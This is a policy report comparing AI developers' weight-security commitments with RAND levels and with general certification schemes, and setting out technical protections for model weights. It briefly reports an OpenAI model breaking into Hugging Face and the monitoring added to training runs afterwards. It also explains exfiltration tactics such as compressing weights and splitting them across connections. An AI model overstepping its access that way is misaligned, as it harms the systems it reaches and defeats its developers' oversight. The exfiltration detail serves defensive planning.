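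Anthropic called this a minor revision. It changed little about outside attackers but substantially narrowed which insiders the standard covers. The old wording covered a senior engineer who decided to steal the weights for personal reasons. The new wording probably excludes that engineer, along with any employee whom a foreign service has recruited, however unskilled. Sophisticated insiders are also the most likely to succeed, since they know where the copies are and how the monitoring works.

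One argument for the narrower scope is that protection against a determined senior engineer is expensive, and a company that cannot provide it should not claim to. An explicit exclusion is more useful to regulators and customers than a broad promise the company cannot keep. Still, the exclusion lets a developer meet ASL-3 without meeting the goal of SL3. On RAND's scale, ASL-3 security falls somewhere between SL2 and SL3, close to Google's 2+, though Google does not exclude any type of insider from 2+.

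### How SL4 became a recommendation

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. By version 3.4, in July, it had moved state-level security from its own requirements to its advice for the industry. Anthropic now recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model. The first could stand in for the few hundred specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons. The second could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or contributes to a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

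Anthropic's own plans for these cases are more modest. For novel weapons, it will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threats. For automated research, it will fund and complete ambitious projects to find ways of protecting weights against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will also log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. Anthropic says the security projects had begun by April 2026. Research into SL4 is useful, but a developer could complete it without reaching SL4.

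Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no party can achieve alone what all would achieve together. The risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one pauses to build better protections while others continue without them, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Google similarly says that the field must adopt SL4 as a whole. Both companies recommend SL4 for the most dangerous models, but neither commits to reaching it alone.

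A simple calculation helps show when a single developer's security matters. Suppose that two developers have equally capable models, that a state tries to steal both, and that the attempts succeed or fail independently. One developer improves its security and cuts the chance that its model is stolen from 30 to 10 percent.

| Chance that the rival loses its model | Chance that the state gets at least one, before | After |
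|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 91% |
| 10% | 37% | 19% |
| The rival has no equal model | 30% | 10% |

Improving one developer's security achieves almost nothing if a rival with a comparable model is nearly defenceless, as Anthropic and Google suggest, but it achieves a great deal if the rival is well defended or the developer is ahead. The collective-action argument is therefore weakest for the developer with the best model, because a thief cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. Theft from a careful developer also gives less careful rivals the model it was trying to handle safely, which is a reason to protect the weights even if nobody else does.

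Anthropic's argument is stronger as a case against promising to stop training. RAND estimates that defences against the most capable states would take around five years to build, so a developer that made SL4 a condition for further training might have to stop for years. A company that foresaw this might quietly reinterpret the condition instead. But removing the condition also removes a strong reason for executives to pay for security measures, because a missing measure would no longer halt training. Anthropic has published its new roadmap goals and intends to grade its own progress on them, but it describes them as goals rather than hard commitments.

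Two parts of the new policy limit the retreat. Anthropic has made some commitments conditional on its competitors, and aims to follow its industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. It also bases the recommended security level on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers and states inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If the most capable states all joined, the recommended level might fall below SL4. Until such a regime exists, all of these states count as potential attackers.

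### Controls without a named attacker

OpenAI uses two documents, and neither names a RAND level. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at High must have security controls while it is still in development. These include several layers of defence, access limited to what each job requires, approval by more than one person for critical changes, round-the-clock monitoring, staged attacks and independent audits.

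These are sensible controls, and some correspond to measures on RAND's lists. But OpenAI describes the opponents only as "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an intern to a foreign intelligence service. It also asks for the same controls in all three areas. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published soon afterwards, objected that principles like these make it impossible to evaluate the level of security, and that the framework lacked accountability. The first objection seems right, because a company could implement every control on the list strongly enough to stop only OC2 attackers, or strongly enough to stop OC4 attackers.

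OpenAI (2026) published its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The newer document sorts models into capability tiers but does not match the tiers to levels of security, so readers cannot tell whether a model in a higher tier gets more protection. It lists encryption, multi-person approval, rate limits on access, staff screening and restricted outgoing connections, and supports the list with certificates and audits under general security standards.

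The written rule for Critical models was stricter. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It had not yet specified any, and expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing each stage.

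Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had concluded that its framework, which mostly dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building, and was already rewriting it. The company had paused some of Astra's training and strengthened its isolation, monitoring and alignment controls, which is at least close to what the old rule required. The new safeguards that Fried lists include training the model to refuse harmful requests, protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. Better isolation and monitoring may also make weights harder to steal, but none of these measures specifies which attackers Astra's weights should be safe from, as a security level would.

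### Knowing when a model has crossed a threshold

Tying a security level to a capability helps only if the developer recognises the capability in time. This is harder for weight security than for protections against misuse, because a developer can delay a model's release until testing is complete, but the weights can be stolen from early in training. Google fully assesses a model's capabilities before its first external release. It also sets alert thresholds, which should give early warning that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google prepares a response plan.

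Tests can also underestimate a model. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs. The system samples every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost. A developer that knew precisely what each model could do would need such monitoring on fewer of them.

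Even careful testing gives unclear answers about a model's ability to do AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. One response is to reverse the burden of proof. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

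The security level should reflect what a thief might eventually get a model to do, as well as what the developer can get it to do now. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower limit on a model's capabilities, because better tools and methods may later get more out of it. The possibility of theft strengthens the case for this caution. If a model on the developer's own servers proves more capable than its tests showed, the developer can add protection, but it cannot protect a copy stolen a year earlier, when the model seemed harmless.

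### Reasons to accept less

Each framework lets the developer apply less protection than the table suggests in some cases. Google will accept a model's risk if the model's security reaches the recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google says this might be so if, for example, its existing security matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It may also lower a recommendation if comparable public models have weaker security, because stronger protection would then have limited additional benefit.

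Comparable open models are a good reason to choose a lower security level, but only if they match the closed model in every dangerous capability. If anyone can download a model with a particular dangerous capability, a thief gains little of that capability by stealing another. In the earlier calculation, the chance that an attacker has such a model is already 100 percent, and one company's security can't reduce it. But an open model that is as good at biology may be much worse at hacking or AI research, and someone who steals the closed model gets all of its abilities.

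A closed model with weak security differs because an attacker still has to steal it. Suppose a rival has a 30 percent chance of having its model stolen and Google has a 10 percent chance of losing an equally capable one. The chance that an attacker gets at least one is 37 percent. If Google relaxed its security to match the rival's, this would rise to 51 percent. Google could still call the weaker level adequate under the clause about matching other developers. If several developers used such a clause, each could justify weaker security by citing the others, and the field could settle below the level that all of them recommend.

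OpenAI has a narrower version. It may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. These conditions make a race to the bottom slower and more visible, but they don't rule it out, because a developer can still lower its safeguards to just above those of a very weak rival. The conditions are easier to apply to open models than to closed ones, because anyone can confirm that weights are available for download, while a rival's security arrangements are mostly secret.

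Anthropic's recommendations have no equivalent list of exceptions, but their wording may have a similar effect. Anthropic asks developers to argue that theft of the weights would not make attackers "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If an open model already gave those attackers the same help, a developer with almost no security could make that argument.

### A model that helps novices make a biological weapon

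Suppose tests show that a new model can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon, which no open model can yet do. All three companies have a threshold for roughly this case.

Google's recommendation depends on how much additional harm to expect from the model. If the expected harm is severe, the model has reached a Critical Capability Level and Google recommends security level 2+. If the harm could be significant but not severe, the model reaches only a lower "tracked" level, for which Google recommends no particular security level and judges whether the existing protection is adequate. Anthropic would keep the model under at least ASL-3 protection. OpenAI would classify it as High and require the corresponding security controls. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the model would fall into Tier 2, for which OpenAI specifies no particular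 security measures.

The choices differ in who should be unable to steal the model. The table uses Anthropic's 2025 definition of the scope of ASL-3 security.

| Possible thief | Google, 2+ | Anthropic, ASL-3 | OpenAI, High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone professional criminal | Covered | Covered | External adversary, strength not specified |
| A crime syndicate | Covered | Covered | External adversary, strength not specified |
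| A senior engineer acting alone | Covered as an insider | Excluded | Internal adversary, strength not specified |
| An employee recruited by a foreign state | Covered as an insider | Excluded | Internal adversary, strength not specified |
| A state's hacking operation | Not covered | Not covered | External adversary, strength not specified |

Google stops at level 2+ on the grounds that the novices who would gain most from the model could not mount a serious theft. That is probably true, but the thief need not be the eventual user. A syndicate might steal the weights to sell them, or an angry engineer might post them online. Either would make the model available to every novice who wanted it, much as happened when Meta's LLaMA leaked. The attackers who matter most for this model are therefore those likely to let a copy spread, whether or not they are interested in biology themselves.

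States are a lesser concern here. A state with a weapons programme already has trained biologists, so it gains little from help designed for novices, and it has good reason to keep a stolen model to itself. It might still lose control of the copy, but that would take a second security failure. If a model has only this dangerous capability, the full goal of SL3, including its protection against insiders, is easier to justify than SL4, and also easier to justify than 2+ or ASL-3, whose weaker protection against insiders leaves open one of the most likely routes to a public leak.

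The answer would change if a comparable open model appeared. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI, so the model being protected would still exceed both thresholds. But Google could decide that a lower level was adequate, and OpenAI could reduce its safeguards if it met its own conditions for doing so. The best open models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent tests, so a comparable open model could appear within about a year. Security for this one capability would then have provided about a year to prepare other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

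## What the general standards certify

A developer that has chosen a security level still has to convince outsiders that it has reached that level. Most of the documents it can offer as evidence come from general schemes that companies were using long before model weights became a concern. OpenAI, for example, describes its security programme as "aligned with" the international standards ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701, and supports it with SOC 2 Type II evaluations. What such documents prove depends on how a company gets them.

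### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 (current edition 2022) is a standard for information security management systems, meaning the policies, people and routines an organisation uses to manage its security risks. The organisation begins by writing a scope statement, which sets out the activities, sites and systems the management system covers. The scope can be the whole company or a single product.

The organisation then assesses its risks. It decides how much risk it will accept, lists the ways in which information within the scope could leak, be corrupted or become unavailable, and estimates how likely and how damaging each would be. It also names an owner for every risk. The standard prescribes no method for estimating likelihood, so two developers with equally valuable weights can reach opposite conclusions about theft by a foreign intelligence service. Both can pass, even if one decides to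 reduce the risk and the other judges it remote and has its owner accept it in writing.

The organisation then decides which controls it needs to address its risks and checks for omissions against Annex A, a reference list of 93 controls (37 organisational, 8 people, 14 physical and 34 technological). It records its decisions in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the chosen controls, the reason for each and whether it is in place, and justifies leaving out any control in Annex A. Most of the controls are short and general. Control 8.12, for example, requires measures against data leakage on systems that handle sensitive information, but sets no minimum strength. An auditor might accept either a filter on outgoing email or hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave a cluster.

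A certification body, itself vetted for competence by a national accreditation body, then audits the organisation in two stages. In the first, auditors read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the organisation does what the documents describe. The organisation must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate, which lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit and carry out a fuller one before renewal.

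The certificate is therefore evidence of orderly management only within its stated scope, and related standards add little for weights. Of the four standards that OpenAI cites, two (ISO/IEC 27018 and 27701) mainly concern personal data, and a third (ISO/IEC 27017) covers cloud services.

### SOC 2

SOC 2 is a scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accounting firm signs an opinion, but nobody issues a certificate, so the common marketing phrase "SOC 2 certified" is strictly incorrect.

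The auditor judges the company against the Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories. Only security is compulsory, and management decides whether to add availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Confidentiality is the optional category most obviously relevant to weights, but it usually concerns information that customers have entrusted to the company. A developer that includes this category may not have listed its own weights among the information covered.

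The criteria state outcomes, such as restricting access to authorised people, and the company writes its own controls to achieve them. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether those controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. Type II is much stronger evidence, because a company can put its controls in order for one day more easily than for six months. Both types include the company's description of its system, and a Type II report also lists each test and its result. An auditor can give a clean opinion even though some tests found exceptions, so the test results are worth reading too.

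Auditors test samples and can miss rare failures, which matters more for weights than for most assets. Suppose 400 people left a developer during the audit period and the developer failed to close the accounts of 8 of them. An auditor who checks 25 departures at random has a 59 percent chance of missing all 8. A customer worried about general sloppiness may tolerate a 2 percent failure rate, but one open account in the right department may be enough for someone trying to steal the weights.

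A company may also "carve out" a supplier from its audit, such as the cloud provider that runs its servers. The audit report then describes what the company expects of the supplier, but the auditor does not test the supplier's controls. If a developer keeps weights in a partner's data centre, a reader needs the partner's report too.

### NIST SP 800-53

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, catalogues more than a thousand controls and enhancements (stronger or more specific versions of a control). It sorts them into 20 families, including access control, personnel security, incident response and supply chain risk management. US federal agencies must select controls from the catalogue, and other organizations can use it voluntarily.

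An agency first gives a system three ratings of low, moderate or high, one each for the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do. The highest of the three becomes the rating of the whole system, a rule NIST calls the high water mark. A system whose theft would be catastrophic is therefore rated high even if a week offline would do little harm. The rating determines the baseline, the set of controls the agency starts from. cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* lists 149 controls and enhancements in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate one and 370 in the high one.

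The agency then tailors the baseline. It may drop controls that don't apply, substitute others, add more, and fill in details that the catalogue leaves open, such as how quickly to close a departing employee's account. It must record its reasons, and responsible officials must approve them. Tailoring is necessary because no list can suit both a payroll database and a training cluster, but it also means that two systems that follow the high baseline can have quite different sets of measures.

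SP 800-53A, a companion guide to SP 800-53, gives procedures for checking whether controls are in place, meet their objectives and produce the desired results (NIST, 2022). An assessor can examine documents and settings, interview staff, or test a mechanism by comparing what it does with what it should do, according to *800-53a*, a set of online notes on the guide. Organisations can use the procedures to assess themselves, though NIST (2021) also allows for independent assessors. A claim of "compliance with SP 800-53" may therefore not have been checked by anyone outside the organisation.

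NIST lists several circumstances that the baselines do not address, including two that matter a great deal for weights: insider threats and advanced persistent threats. The latter are skilled attackers, often working for states, who stay inside a network for a long time. An organisation facing either threat probably needs additional controls. RAND designed its upper three levels for these attackers.

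The catalogue contains relevant measures. One enhancement, SC-7(10), concerns preventing exfiltration, and another, AC-3(2), requires two people to authorise chosen actions. Neither is in the low, moderate or high baseline. A developer could implement all 370 items of the high baseline and still let a single administrator copy the weights, so the controls a developer adds to the baseline matter more for protecting weights than the baseline itself.

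### FedRAMP and the defence cloud levels

FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for use by federal agencies. For years it adapted SP 800-53's three baselines for commercial clouds, so a "FedRAMP High" service had undergone an independent assessment against a demanding set of controls. New rules took effect in July 2026. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* announced that classes A to D would replace low, moderate and high. The older certification route, Rev5, closes to new applicants in June 2027 in favour of a more automated one, 20x. FedRAMP also removed most of the values it had set for the blanks in SP 800-53's controls, and now expects providers to choose their own.

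In its guidance to agencies, FedRAMP states that the new classes indicate "the level of assurance provided, not the level of security". A provider in a higher class commits to giving agencies more evidence, more often, and some services with excellent security settle for Class A or B because the additional reporting is expensive. FedRAMP also warns agencies against treating the classes as one-for-one replacements for the old levels, although its July announcement (FedRAMP, 2026) described Class B as an updated version of Low and Class C as the replacement for Moderate. A provider can apply for Class A with only a SOC 2 Type II report, so the Class A and SOC 2 entries on a trust page may rest partly on the same audit.

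The Department of Defense sets further requirements for clouds that hold its data. Its information systems agency grants the authorisation, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*. Trust Atlas' *DoD Impact Levels (IL4 / IL5 / IL6)* describes four levels. IL2 and IL4 build on FedRAMP Moderate, and IL5 builds on FedRAMP High. IL6, for information classified up to Secret, requires staff with security clearances and infrastructure isolated on the department's classified network. IL6 is the most demanding level, but the *SL5 Control Catalog*, which attempts to define how to protect AI development against states, uses it only as a starting point and adds new controls.

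These levels depend on the sensitivity of the government's data, and they cover the environment that holds it. When a developer installs a model in an IL6 cloud, the isolation protects the copy of the weights there but not the copies on the developer's commercial servers, which a thief would presumably target instead.

### NIST's unfinished overlays for AI

An overlay adapts SP 800-53 to a particular technology or use by selecting and modifying controls, setting the values they leave open and adding guidance. NIST is developing a series of overlays for AI, which it says organisations are free to ignore. One planned overlay is for AI developers. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists model weights among the components that the series covers. The series could become the closest thing to an official US control list for weights.

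NIST's AI security overlays have been slow to arrive. NIST first hoped to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline and moved the target to the end of June. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible, expected a draft on predictive AI that summer, one on AI agents by early autumn, and final versions by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The January outline was still the newest document on the project's page when NIST last updated it, on 20 October. That update renamed the overlays to follow an executive order of 29 September, which told departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

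The outline covers organisations that use predictive AI, for example to forecast when machinery will need maintenance or to screen job applicants. It includes SC-7(10), the enhancement on exfiltration, but only adds explanatory discussion to it. NIST (2026) also assumes that the AI systems have a moderate impact rating and that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place. A moderate rating is reasonable for a tool that screens job applicants, but it looks too low for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since the high rating exists for losses with severe or catastrophic effects. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption, and the volume for developers would be the natural place to change it.

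### The three schemes compared

| | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 | NIST SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The steps of the management process | The security criteria and the form of the report | The catalogue and three baselines |
| What the organisation chooses | Scope, acceptable risk, controls | System described, optional categories, controls, period | Impact rating, tailoring, many parameter values |
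| Who checks | An accredited certification body | An independent accounting firm | The organisation itself or outside assessors; FedRAMP adds its own review |
| What outsiders see | The certificate; sometimes the Statement of Applicability | Usually the full report only under a confidentiality agreement | The catalogue; rarely an organisation's own security plan |
| Is an attacker named? | No | No | No; the baselines leave out insiders and persistent attackers |

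NIST publishes a table matching its controls to those of ISO/IEC 27001, but warns readers not to assume that matched controls are equivalent. A developer therefore can't treat a certificate under one scheme as proof that it complies with another. The row on what the organisation chooses probably matters most to anyone assessing a developer, because under all three schemes the developer has a large say in what the assessment covers.

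### Reading a developer's certificates

The leading developers hold similar security credentials. OpenAI has ISO certificates, SOC 2 reports and a FedRAMP Moderate authorisation obtained through the 20x route. Anthropic's trust centre lists ISO/IEC 27001:2022, SOC 2 Type I and Type II, and ISO/IEC 42001, a newer management standard for AI. Google Cloud lists all the ISO standards mentioned so far, along with SOC 2 and FedRAMP High. These credentials are of little use for ranking the developers, because rivals with different safety policies hold such similar ones.

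Reading a security certificate starts with its scope, and OpenAI's certificates are a good example. OpenAI states that its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the management system for its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products and programmes against three audit frameworks. Customers buy everything on both lists.

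None of the named products is a training cluster. The inference servers behind the API plausibly fall within the certified boundary, because the API can't run without weights. The training cluster, the checkpoints and the researchers' machines may share login systems and staff procedures with the products, in which case some of the audited controls would protect them too, but a reader has no grounds for assuming that an auditor examined them. OpenAI's governance framework says that the company's security programme protects model weights, and it cites the certification as one of the ways the company validates its controls, but the certificate could still cover less than the programme does.

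The Statement of Applicability, which OpenAI lists among the documents on its trust portal, shows which controls were excluded. The entries relevant to weights include privileged access (control 8.2), data leakage prevention (8.12), separation of networks (8.22) and physical entry (7.2). A company may have a good reason to exclude a control. If it rents all its servers, for example, it might leave some physical controls to the provider, whose audit then becomes the relevant one. An entry marking 8.12 as implemented shows only that some measure against leakage exists.

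A SOC 2 Type II report covers a tested period, whereas an ISO certificate has only dates of validity. If a report covers October to March, reaches customers in May and is still the latest in September, its most recent evidence is by then about six months old. Companies often cover the gap with a letter in which management states that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has tested that claim. Such a report would not have covered the OpenAI incident that began in late May, even if the auditors had included the research cluster.

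The FedRAMP authorisation is narrower still. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes separate versions of the two products, with fewer features than the commercial ones. OpenAI lets agencies, but not the general public, review the scope of the assessment, the division of responsibilities and the supporting evidence. A regulator interested in model weights could reasonably ask for the same material about the training environment.

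### Do certified firms suffer fewer breaches?

The limits of the audits would matter less if certified companies were breached much less often than similar uncertified ones. There is little direct evidence on whether this is true of ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. The comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to seek certification and many breaches never become public. The better studies address related questions, mostly in American health care, where the law requires hospitals to report breaches.

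*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. It distinguished hospitals that had probably built security technology into daily work (substantive adopters) from those that had probably adopted it to look respectable (symbolic adopters). More security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It was less effective among symbolic adopters, and even substantive adopters took time to benefit. These labels are uncertain because they were inferred from traits such as a hospital's size, age and ownership. Still, the finding weighs against judging security by the number of controls, and it gives some support to ISO/IEC 27001's emphasis on routine.

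Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that organisations which invested in security before a breach had lower rates of later failure than those which invested after one. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. This might mean that firms comply half-heartedly when forced to invest. It might equally mean that the firms which invested voluntarily were already more careful, and that their care explains the difference. If regulators or customers demand a certificate, it could become weaker evidence of a firm's care, because careless firms would get it too.

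The most favourable results come from Cyber Essentials, a British scheme with five basic technical controls, including firewalls and prompt software updates. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) examined 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and found that the controls at least partly mitigated nearly all of them. The study avoids self-selection because it tested the controls rather than the firms that choose them, but it covers only attackers who use common tools. The British government also reports that organisations with the controls in place make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. That gap is so large that the controls probably explain some of it, though firms that seek certification are likely to be careful in other ways too.

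One often-quoted finding is weaker evidence that compliance prevents breaches than it sounds. Verizon said in 2015 that none of the companies its investigators had examined after payment card breaches over ten years had been fully compliant with the card industry's security standard when they were breached. But investigators who search a company after a breach will nearly always find a lapse, and Verizon also reported that about four in five companies failed an interim compliance check, so non-compliance was common in any case. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013 and lost the details of about 40 million cards that winter. If people conclude after every breach that the company can't really have been compliant, the standard can never be shown to have failed, and it is useless to someone who has to rely on the certificate beforehand.

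Certification can even be a bad sign when untrustworthy applicants are more likely to seek it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked little, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. An ISO or SOC 2 audit is far more thorough, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that a certificate's value depends on how hard it is for a bad applicant to get.

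None of this research concerns model weights or attackers with a state's resources. It supports the fairly modest claim that basic controls, properly embedded, prevent a good share of ordinary attacks.

### Orderly management and a hostile state

Critics of relying on certificates object that orderly management won't keep out a state attacker. Auditors check that the company follows its own rules, but they don't try to break in as an intelligence service would. Such a service may get in by exploiting a new software flaw or recruiting an employee, even if the company's rules are followed.

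Defenders of the standards reply that most intrusions, including many by states, begin with basic failures. Two intrusions at Microsoft in 2023 support this view. Late that year, hackers from Russian intelligence got into its corporate email by guessing the password of an old test account that had no second login check. Earlier in the year, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials using a stolen Microsoft signing key that the company should already have retired. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated the China-linked intrusion and concluded that it was preventable. General standards call for both strong logins and the retirement of old keys.

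Yet Microsoft's cloud services held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and FedRAMP High authorisations at the time. These episodes therefore show that the standards address the right failures, but that certification didn't prevent them. An audit sample can also miss an old test account, or a scope statement can leave it out.

The defenders are right about how often basic failures matter, but less right about what happens after a developer fixes them. A criminal who finds no easy way in will usually try another company, but a state that wants one particular model will try something harder, such as exploiting a software flaw that nobody else has found. Good practice is still worth something because it makes the state spend more, but it doesn't make the state give up.

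How much a certificate should count therefore depends on the security level being claimed. A Type II report that covered every place where the weights are held would be useful evidence for a claim of SL2, which requires little beyond good practice. For SL3, it would cover perhaps the routine half of the requirements and would not establish whether a trusted engineer could steal a copy. It would add very little to a claim of SL4.

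Developers could get more out of these schemes than they do now, because the schemes leave so much to their choice. A developer could include the training cluster in the scope statement, list insider theft as a risk it will not accept, add SC-7(10) and two-person authorisation to its controls, and have the SOC 2 auditor test both controls over a full year. The standards allow all of this, but they don't specify how strong any of these measures would have to be.

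## Turning a level into measures for weights

RAND's benchmarks specify how strong each measure should be more precisely than the general standards do. The table shows the level at which the main measures for weights first appear and how they become stricter at higher levels.

| Measure | Enters at | Stricter form |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage | SL1: 128-bit, on a best-effort basis | SL2: 256-bit, with all keys in a key management system |
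| Tracking of copies | SL2 | SL3: a few central stores on dedicated machines |
| Approval by more than one person | SL3 | SL5: supervised physical access for everyone |
| Interfaces that resist copying | SL3 | SL4: specialised hardware for all external interfaces |
| Insider threat programme | SL3 | SL4: occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | SL5: mathematical verification of key hardware |
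| Hardware limit on outgoing data | SL4 | SL5: most communication disabled in hardware |
| Isolation of stored weights | SL4 | SL5: a completely isolated network |
| Supply chain checks | SL1: reputation of important software | SL2: review of all vendors; SL5: only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |

### Storage and access

Every other measure depends on knowing where the weights are. At SL2, a developer either blocks the creation of unapproved copies or regularly searches its network for them. Searching for known file names or digital fingerprints will miss some copies, because weights that a researcher has converted to lower precision or split across several files match neither. Central storage at SL3 leaves fewer places to search, but the inference servers still need their own copies, so the developer's register of copies has to include those too.

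If two people must approve access to the weights, nobody can open or copy them alone. This also helps against outsiders, since someone who steals one employee's login still has to persuade a second person. But an approver who gets thirty similar requests a day may start approving them without checking. Even a careful approver may not be able to tell theft from ordinary work, because an engineer who plans to steal the weights will probably have a legitimate reason to request access.

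Most staff never need the weights file itself. At SL3 they work through a small program that reads the weights and carries out their requests, such as running the model on a set of questions. RAND recommends that this program offer only simple kinds of access and contain as little outside code as possible, because each additional feature gives an attacker another place to find a flaw. This arrangement is poorly suited to some research, such as the study of how a model works internally. Those researchers need to read many individual weights, and an interface that returns any weight on request could eventually be used to copy all of them.

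### Encryption while the model runs

Encryption makes the weights on a stolen drive unreadable without the key. But ordinary chips can't compute with encrypted numbers, so a server has to decrypt the weights before running the model, and an attacker who controls the server can then read them.

Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of the processor. When the processor starts, it measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the hardware, a step called attestation. A separate key server checks the signed measurement against a list of approved software and releases the decryption key only if it finds a match. An administrator with full control of the rest of the machine then sees only encrypted data.

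Confidential computing fails if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, or if someone with physical access can read the chip directly. Many of RAND's experts independently named it as the next strategic step for weight security, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production use. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues later consulted ranked it fourth among all priorities in AI security. They ranked a related idea, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, eighth. The module would return a model's answers while keeping its weights inside, similar to the sealed devices that banks and certificate issuers already use to sign messages without revealing the secret key.

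### Isolation, staff and suppliers

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to outside networks. People still have to carry software in and results out, and attackers have long exploited this. RAND cites Ramsay, a spying toolkit built for isolated networks, and Stuxnet, a program that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant. According to one press account that RAND cites, a mole working for Dutch intelligence helped get Stuxnet into the plant. According to another account, it got in through hacked suppliers. In either case, the isolated plant still depended on the people and companies it trusted.

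Vetting staff takes more than checking for debts or divided loyalties. RAND points out that a foreign intelligence service need not tell its recruits whom they are working for. It can invent a cause to suit the employee, so that someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive believes they are helping a campaign for transparency. Such a person could pass a background check without lying. RAND also warns that capable states train candidates before they apply, and because many companies hire by similar criteria, a state can prepare an agent long before it chooses a target.

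Supply chains are hard to check because they have many layers. A developer can inspect its chip vendor, but that vendor has suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. Software is no easier to check, as the attack on OpenAI through the TanStack library showed. SL5 largely avoids the problem by limiting a developer to components that it builds itself or gets from an extremely reliable source, but this would rule out much of the software that AI researchers use every day.

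### How much a bandwidth limit helps

All these measures can fail without the developer noticing. A limit on how fast data can leave is meant to help even then, because it doesn't depend on recognising the thief. It relies on the size of the weights. Copying S bits over a connection that carries r bits per second takes S/r seconds. The trillion-parameter model that takes up 2 terabytes has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so at 100 kilobits per second (10⁵ bits) the transfer takes 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

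The thief can improve on this in two ways. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to 500 gigabytes. And if the developer runs the model in several places, each with its own copy and limit, the thief can take a different part from each. The last column assumes 20 such places.

| Limit on each connection | Full copy, one connection | Compressed copy, one connection | Compressed copy, 20 connections |
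|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 3.3 minutes |
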